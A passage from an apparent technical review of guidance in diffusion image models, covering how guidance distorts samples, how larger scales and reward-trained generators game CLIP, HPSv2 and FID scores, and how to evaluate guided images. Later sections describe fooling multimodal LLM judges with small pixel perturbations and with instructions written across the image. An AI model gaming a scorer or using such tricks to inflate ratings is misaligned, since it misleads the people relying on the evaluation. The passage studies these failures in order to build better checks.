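The same reasoning applies to a guided prediction. At each noise level one could remove the circulating part and keep a pure gradient, and with infinitely small steps the distribution of images would not change. So for any classifier-free sampler, some sampler that follows gradients could in principle produce equally good or equally bad images. The circulating part therefore can't be what prevents adversarial images. In practice it can slow sampling down, as *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022) found in a small example, but slower sampling doesn't prevent adversarial images either.

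Whether or not its own predictions are gradients, classifier-free guidance never uses the gradient of a network trained only to assign labels.

### Where strong guidance sends the images

Ho and Salimans described guidance with weight w as approximate sampling from a sharpened distribution, in which each image's probability is multiplied by a power of its class probability:

p(x) · p(c | x)^(1+w)

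Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that guidance does not sample from the sharpened distribution. The sampler works on noisy images, so to do that it would need the score function of the sharpened distribution with noise added. Guidance instead sharpens distributions that already contain noise, which gives a different result.

Chidambaram and colleagues give an example with two classes that don't overlap. The class probability p(c | x) is then 1 for every image of the wanted class and 0 for every other image, so the sharpened distribution, which raises this probability to a power, is the same at every scale. But as the scale rises, the guided samples gather at the edge of the wanted class farthest from the other class. For classes that occupy two separate intervals, they prove that a large scale puts nearly every sample close to the outer end of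 the wanted class's interval.

This happens even when the predictions are exact and there is no numerical error, and their analysis applies to both kinds of guidance. Guidance can therefore reduce variety and push samples toward extreme examples without exploiting a classifier's blind spots. This could plausibly contribute to the rising Inception Scores, since extreme members of a class are often easy to recognise.

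In the example with two intervals, a strongly guided sample first overshoots the edge of the data and then returns. The networks have seen little training data there, so small prediction errors can stop the sample from returning. For any error above zero, Chidambaram and colleagues construct a case where a large enough scale takes nearly all samples outside the data. They suggest using the largest scale that doesn't cause the overshoot. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) points out that their analysis covers one-dimensional data with two components, which is far simpler than photographs.

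For more general data, *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) proves that guidance lowers the average of 1 / p(c | x) over the generated images. Images that hardly fit their label dominate this average. An image with a class probability of 0.01 contributes 100, while one with 0.9 contributes about 1.1. Guidance could therefore lower the average mainly by removing the worst-fitting images. The result gives little information about how natural or varied the remaining images are.

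Zhao and Schwing compared classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance on one-dimensional data with two narrow classes, at −1 and +1. Both methods pushed samples away from the boundary between the classes. With classifier guidance, a linear and a non-linear classifier sent samples along very different paths from the same starting noise, using the same diffusion model. Zhao and Schwing also found that a conditional model and a classifier-guided one behaved differently at guidance scale 1, and they questioned the derivation's assumption that the added noise doesn't depend on the class. That assumption holds by construction, so errors in the trained networks are a more likely cause of the difference.

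*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) still describes the method as poorly understood. In its simplified model, the images for a caption form many clusters, but the prediction without the caption treats them as one broad cloud. Guidance then concentrates the samples around a single point, the image the conditional model produces when it starts from zero noise. The paper reports that large image models behave as this theory predicts.

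### Amplifying a model's errors

Backour and colleagues question whether label information is the main reason guidance works. They trained a small ImageNet model with label dropping and used a much larger model's predictions as a stand-in for perfect ones. This let them separate the guidance term into label information and error.

At high noise levels, the guidance term consisted almost entirely of label information, and guidance made FID worse. At lower noise levels, the term was smaller than the model's own error, and a growing share of it, from 17% to 42%, depended on the random seed of the training run. Guidance in this range improved FID by 4% to 10%, so the improvement came where the implicit classifier's signal was weakest relative to the errors.

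They also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its published scale of s = 4.5. The guided prediction was less accurate than the conditional prediction alone at every step, with up to four times the error, although guidance at such scales improves the images.

In their explanation, the clean-image estimate varies less than real images because it is an average, and amplifying the difference between a stronger and a weaker prediction restores the missing variation. Backour and colleagues turned this into a rule that chooses the scale at which guided estimates vary as much as real data. Without any tuning, the rule gave a scale of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose published scale is 7.5. Across eleven models of images, video, audio, human movement and simulated worlds, the predicted and published scales had a rank correlation of 0.96.

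The theory also predicts that guidance can work without any difference in labels. Backour and colleagues gave the same captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to CommonCanvas, a similar model trained on different images. Steering either model away from the other improved its FID. This result is hard to explain if guidance only sharpens a classifier's signal.

They acknowledge that the theory leaves out the label information in classifier-free guidance, which may explain why only positive scales work there. According to the theory, FID can still improve without adversarial patterns because the unguided images varied too little.

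### Measures that reward a larger scale

A metric can mislead even when no scorer takes part in sampling, because people use the metric to choose the guidance scale. Backour and colleagues compared several guidance scales for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In an informal blind test, 41 people cast 1,458 votes between pairs of images, and the researchers computed Elo ratings from the votes. The test did not include the scale with the best CLIP score.

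| Scale s | Reason for the choice | FID | CLIP score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Best FID | 13.40 | 0.2613 | 874 |
| 2.4 | Best distance in the features of DINOv2 | 15.60 | 0.2680 | 985 |
| 4.14 | Variance rule | 20.15 | 0.2713 | 1048 |
| 11.5 | Best CLIP score | 23.26 | 0.2740 | – |

People gave the lowest ratings to images made at the guidance scale with the best FID. By the Elo formula, people would prefer an image made with the variance rule to one made at that scale about 73% of the time. In this range, people liked the images less as FID improved, so FID understated the benefit of guidance.

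Scorers trained on human preferences have the opposite bias. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that for Stable Diffusion XL, the CLIP score, HPSv2 and ImageReward kept rising as s increased from 5.5 to 20, even when the images became oversaturated and showed defects. For the caption "An astronaut riding a horse", HPSv2 rose from 31.45 at s = 5.5 to 32.60 at s = 20. One proposed cause is that people tend to choose colourful pictures, so scorers trained on their choices favour strong colours.

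This bias can make a new guidance method look better than it is. *Guidance Matters* therefore measures how far a method moves the noise prediction along the ordinary guidance direction and converts that distance into an effective scale. It then compares the method with classifier-free guidance at that scale.

The researchers applied this test to eight methods. One was their own, designed to score well without improving the images. It blanks out random words in the caption to create a weaker prediction and steers away from it. On one set of 100 captions, HPSv2 scored this method's images higher than those of standard guidance 62% of the time, but only 48% once the scales matched. Most of the other methods also lost much of their advantage. Z-Sampling, the strongest, kept an average win rate of 69% across five scorers, down from 73%. These win rates show how much of an advantage a larger scale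 can explain, but they come from automatic scorers and don't measure what people would prefer.

The result concerns Ho and Salimans's question directly. A method without a classifier can also game a metric, simply through a larger scale.

### Schedules in place of a single scale

Pokle and colleagues call classifier-free guidance the standard way to make diffusion models follow a label or caption. Most systems use one guidance scale throughout sampling, but a scale that works well midway may be harmful at high noise. Several researchers have therefore designed schedules by hand. Interval guidance guides only within a range of noise levels, while other schedules raise the scale steadily or let it peak in the middle.

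Backour and colleagues applied their variance rule at each noise level to get a schedule with no settings to tune. In their human comparison it was rated 1088, against 1054, 992 and 959 for three hand-designed schedules, though the margins of error of the top two overlap.

Pokle and colleagues instead train a small network to choose the guidance scale from the time, the caption and the current noisy image. The word "adversarial" in their title refers to GAN-style training, in which a discriminator learns to tell partly generated images from real images with the same amount of noise, and the small network learns to make the two hard to distinguish. The training also rewards higher CLIP similarity.

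On photographs with captions, their smaller model reached a CLIP score of 0.3048, compared with 0.3044 for a constant scale. HPSv2 rose from 0.2817 to 0.2829, while FID worsened from 29.73 to 31.31. Interval guidance had a much better FID of 25.57 but a lower CLIP score of 0.3032. The gains in CLIP score are tiny and partly circular, because training also used CLIP.

The CLIP reward is less able to produce adversarial images here than in CLIP guidance. The small network chooses one number per step, which only scales the difference between two predictions of the diffusion model, so it can't add an arbitrary pattern to the pixels. It could still learn to choose larger scales because they raise CLIP and HPSv2 scores, and ruling this out would require a comparison at matched effective scales.

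## Checking guided images with other scorers and human judges

A high rating from the guiding scorer can't confirm that an image shows the requested content, and a high rating from a closely related scorer is only weak evidence. Nichol and colleagues' GLIDE study tested how much this can distort a comparison by evaluating CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance first with automatic measures and then with human judges.

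### CLIP score against human raters in GLIDE

They generated 64 × 64 images for MS COCO captions at a range of guidance scales and plotted precision against recall, Inception Score against FID, and CLIP score against FID. In each plot, a higher scale improved one measure and worsened the other, so the better method is the one that worsens the second measure less for the same gain in the first. Classifier-free guidance was better almost everywhere on the first two plots. On the third, CLIP guidance was better, and it raised the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance could.

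Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial images for the CLIP model that computed the score. To check, they showed people pairs of 256 × 256 images and asked either which matched the caption better or which looked more photorealistic. If a rater answered that neither was clearly better, each method received half a win.

A first round of comparisons identified the best scale for each method, 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. The two scales multiply different quantities, so their values aren't comparable. The final round compared both methods with unguided sampling, using 1,000 comparisons for each question. The results are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

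| Elo rating for | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | −88.6 | −73.2 | 82.7 |
| Caption match | −106.2 | 29.3 | 110.9 |

The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

On photorealism, classifier-free guidance leads CLIP guidance by 155.9 points, equivalent to a 71% win rate. On caption match it leads by 81.6 points, equivalent to a 62% win rate. These rates count a tie as half a win, so 62% could mean 40% outright wins, 44% ties and 16% losses.

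Raters preferred CLIP guidance to unguided sampling 69% of the time on caption match. Faint patterns alone would have left that share near 50%, so CLIP guidance did bring images closer to their captions. But the CLIP score overstated the improvement, because CLIP guidance scored higher than classifier-free guidance while people ranked it lower. The results don't show how large the overstatement was, partly because the curves are for 64 × 64 images and the raters saw enlarged ones.

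On photorealism, CLIP guidance beat unguided sampling only 52% of the time. Even if all 1,000 comparisons had been between these two methods, the share would typically vary by about 1.6 points by chance, so this is very weak evidence of any gain.

### Transferred patterns or a shared preference

A noise-aware ViT-L CLIP model guided the images, and a different CLIP model, OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, scored them. Half of the guiding model's training data came from the original CLIP dataset and half from the dataset for DALL-E, an earlier text-to-image model from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained the scoring model on the original CLIP dataset. Patterns that worked only on the guiding model would not have raised the score.

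The human test revealed the disagreement but not its cause, and two explanations remain. Adversarial patterns may have transferred from one CLIP model to the other, or CLIP models may share a preference that people lack, perhaps for pictures that repeat the object or show the caption as text. Rescoring the images after small alterations, or with an adversarially robust CLIP model, would help to tell the two apart. Faint patterns should lose most of their effect under either check, but a shared preference for something visible should remain.

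The same study also contains evidence that CLIP can be a useful judge of images that were not optimised against it. People preferred GLIDE's images to DALL-E's for caption match 83% of the time. When DALL-E produced many images per caption and CLIP picked the best, GLIDE's share fell to 71% for caption match, but only from 91% to 89% for photorealism. CLIP picked among finished images, without using gradients to change them.

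### The VQGAN-CLIP ratings

Crowson and colleagues found the opposite order for the two kinds of guidance. They compared VQGAN-CLIP with GLIDE and minDALL-E, a small independent reimplementation of DALL-E, by asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how well images matched 12 prompts.

| System | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| GLIDE, classifier-free guidance | 2.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| GLIDE, CLIP guidance | 3.3 |
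| VQGAN-CLIP | 4.6 |

GLIDE's CLIP guidance had a higher mean than its classifier-free guidance on ten prompts and the same mean on the other two. VQGAN-CLIP ranked first on eleven of the twelve, even though Crowson and colleagues showed its first attempt at each prompt and the best of five attempts for the other methods.

The generator probably accounts for much of the difference from GLIDE's own test. Crowson and colleagues were not given access to OpenAI's 3.5-billion-parameter model, so they used the small released model, which was trained on filtered images without people. Classifier-free guidance uses only what the diffusion model has learned, while CLIP guidance adds what a second network has learned, so a weak generator has more to gain from CLIP. In a separate test of model size by Nichol and colleagues, a model as small as the released one, but trained on the full data, lost to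 the large model in 65% of comparisons on photorealism and 60% on caption match, with classifier-free guidance for both.

Crowson and colleagues also used different prompts, which they chose from experience with such systems without first trying them on the models. Several asked for an artistic style, such as "a charcoal drawing of a cathedral", whereas MS COCO captions describe everyday photographs.

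The raters also gave a single score and were told to prioritize matching the prompt over image quality. This left out photorealism, where classifier-free guidance had its largest lead in GLIDE's test. This omission can't explain the whole reversal, because GLIDE's raters also preferred classifier-free guidance on caption match. With only 12 prompts, one unusual result can move a mean by a third of a point.

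The ratings are still good evidence that people saw the requested content in VQGAN-CLIP's pictures, and an invisible pattern could not have made them see it. Crowson and colleagues also ran a small check that didn't involve CLIP. They generated six pictures in the styles of named artists and submitted each to Google's reverse image search. The closest match was always a real painting by the named artist.

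### A procedure for checking

An evaluation of guided images can combine several checks that fail in different ways:

1. Generate each image with and without guidance from the same random start, at several guidance scales.
2. Report the guiding scorer's rating by itself. A low rating reveals a programming error or a scale that is too small, but a high rating is no evidence of the content.
3. Rate the images with a scorer that had different training and, if possible, a different task.
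4. Rate them again after small alterations.
5. Compute FID separately for each requested class.
6. Ask people, without telling them which method made which image.

Each result needs its own column. An average over all of them would hide the disagreements that expose a gamed score.

### Scorers with different training

A scorer with different training can show that a gain is spurious when a related scorer would confirm it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes training a small generator to raise HPS, a preference scorer built on CLIP. The HPS score rose, as did an aesthetic score that also uses CLIP's features, but scores from an object detector and a separate network that judges whether images match their prompts fell as training went on. When the generator was trained on the object detector's score instead, the preference and aesthetic scores fell.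 Guided images can be checked by comparing scorers in the same way.

Several scorers can agree on an image that people would reject at a glance, because different scorers can miss the same defect. The same researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one intact image and one with a visible fault such as a duplicated limb or a bent racket. Eight existing scorers rated the intact image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 50%.

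Adversarially robust CLIP models are a natural second scorer for CLIP-guided images. Croce and colleagues tested whether a model agrees with people about which of two images is more like a third. They also changed the third image by at most 4/255 per pixel value to try to mislead the model.

| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Agreement with people | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust (FARE) | 91.1% | 71.8% |
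| Robust (TeCoA) | 91.0% | 79.1% |

On a second collection, of small distorted image patches, the FARE model's agreement fell from 74.1% to 20.3%, so the protection varies with the kind of image. The test also compares images with other images, not with captions. Since a robust CLIP starts as an ordinary one, it probably keeps CLIP's biases, including any bias toward written captions.

### Vision-language models as judges

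A newer kind of judge is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The evaluator gives it the image and caption, then either asks for a rating or asks whether the image matches the caption and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score.

These judges can be fooled by images optimised directly against them. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, changed each pixel value in 750 DALL-E 3 images by at most 8/255. This raised the average rating from the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the yes-or-no question, from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100. A vision-language model that guides the images therefore can't certify them any better than CLIP can.

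Images optimised to raise one model's ratings can have much less effect on a judge that took no part in the guidance. Wang and colleagues optimised images against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested them with three prompts that ask for a rating. Ratings rose by 11.2 to 13.0 points on that model, by 3.6 to 6.1 points on the larger 32-billion-parameter version, and by 0.02 to 0.7 points on GPT-5. Wang and colleagues count the GPT-5 result as a successful transfer. But adding random noise moved the smaller Qwen model's ratings by up to 0.8 points, so the effect on GPT-5 is too small to matter for an evaluation.

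Another of their tests, which is closer to CLIP guidance, used an older attack that raises the match between image and caption in a separate model such as CLIP. Across six ways of asking and two open judges, ratings changed by between −1.6 and +0.8 points. This suggests that a vision-language judge can catch faint patterns made for CLIP. The test is limited because the images already fitted their captions fairly well, and guidance can change an image by far more than 8/255.

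Vision-language judges are more vulnerable to visible changes. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues applied simple edits to 500 generated images and compared eight judges' ratings before and after. Writing the whole instruction across the picture was the most reliable edit, and it raised the average rating for every judge and every type of image. The increase was 4% to 7% for GPT-4.1, 8% to 44% for GPT-4o and 39% to 110% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. CLIP guidance sometimes writes the caption into the picture, so CLIP and a vision-language judge may both rate such an image too highly, and a person has to check the images for text.

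Brightening the picture also raised most ratings, which matters because strong guidance can change colours. Many of these effects were only a few percent, with 100 images per type, and some could be chance. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes, the gain from adding a black border fell only from 10.4% to 10.1%. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the gain to 7.4%.

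The strongest judges in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. However, Hwang and colleagues found that larger judges were not consistently harder to fool, as GPT-4o was fooled slightly more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

### Rescoring after small alterations

An evaluator can check an image without a second network by slightly cropping, blurring or compressing it, rating it again with the same scorer and looking for a large drop in the score. This drop is similar to the gap between plain CLIP similarity and AugCLIP in FuseDream.

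Wang and colleagues tested altered versions of their optimised images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the yes-or-no question. The unaltered images had gained 13.6 points. The gain fell to 4.5 points after random crops, 9.5 after blurring and 11.7 after JPEG compression. They then optimised a second set of images with such alterations included in the process. These images gained 13.5 points unaltered, 12.4 after crops and 16.1 after JPEG compression.

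The second set better represents much of CLIP guidance, because VQGAN-CLIP and many later programs already average over altered copies. For images from these programs, passing the check is weak evidence. Using alterations that the guidance did not include should make the check stricter, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. The check also misses written captions and textures that raise the rating wherever they appear.

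Alterations can also lower the rating of a good image. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, blurring unoptimised images lowered this judge's average rating by 8 points. It is therefore useful to compare the drop for guided images with the drop for unguided ones.

### FID for each requested class

The overall FID, measured against the whole data set, can rise even when guidance works, because the guided images come from a narrower part of the data. Lee and Lee therefore also measure a target FID against real images of the target, as in their bird test. If the overall FID rises while the target FID falls, guidance has moved the images toward the target. If both rise, guidance has damaged the images. They repeat the comparison at 5 to 10 guidance strengths, since one well-chosen strength can hide the point where damage begins. The target FID catches what they call "adversarial-like successes"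 if enough of the images look wrong.

Small samples seriously limit FID because they raise the score even for real images. *What FID Hides* (2026) reports an FID of 58.6 between two sets of real ImageNet images, with 512 images in the tested set. A class with a few dozen generated images will therefore have a high FID whatever their quality. Comparisons are fair only between equal numbers of images, preferably reported with the FID of the same number of real images.

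The same study attacked FID in a similar way to the attack in the previous section, but matched only the mean and covariance of the Inception features. The 512 unrecognisable images reached an FID of 24.7, much better than that of real images. KID, a related measure, also failed to separate them from real images. The study's own measure, ZID, separated them clearly, scoring 17.2 for the optimised images and 0.86 for held-out real ones.

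Ordinary guidance doesn't target FID in this way, but some generators have been trained on it directly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) used the Fréchet distance behind FID as a training loss. Models trained on newer networks' features produced better-looking images than models trained on Inception's, but often had a worse FID. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for generators whose Fréchet distance improves much faster in the features used for training than in held-out features. For generators trained on FID, FID is the guiding scorer's rating and belongs in step 2.

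FID also depends on which real images the evaluator chooses. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found, across six data sets, that how densely the real images cluster affects how FID responds to better image quality. Replacing Inception with the newer network DINOv2 did not remove this dependence. An FID of 30 for one class and 40 for another therefore doesn't show that the first class has better images.

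FID compares sets of images, so it can't measure the quality of a single one. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) uses the term "sign reversal" for changes that improve individual images but worsen FID, such as a higher classifier-free guidance scale or more sampling steps. GLIDE showed the same disagreement, with its best FID at a guidance scale of 1.5 while human raters preferred 3.0.

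### Asking people

Only people can directly settle whether the requested content is visible, but the design of the study matters. GLIDE's separate questions about realism and caption match are worth copying, because a single combined question would have hidden that CLIP guidance improved the match but did almost nothing for realism. Including unguided images is just as important, because they show whether guidance helped.

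A study needs more comparisons to detect a smaller difference. If two methods are equally good, the share of wins after n comparisons typically differs from 50% by about 50 / √n percentage points. A 55% share is twice that far from 50% after 400 comparisons, while a 52% share is twice that far only after 2,500. Crowson and colleagues' 12 prompts were enough to separate 4.6 from 3.3, but could not have detected a small difference.

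Raters who see the caption may also read it into an ambiguous picture. A stricter test is to hide the caption and ask raters what the image shows. This would catch most invisible patterns and scattered textures. But ordinary raters can't tell whether a realistic bird belongs to the requested species, so narrow classes need experts or a separately trained classifier.

People who judge one pair at a time also can't see a loss of variety. A generator that returned nearly the same convincing corgi for every random start could win every comparison. Measuring recall, or looking at a grid of many images for one caption, reveals the repetition.
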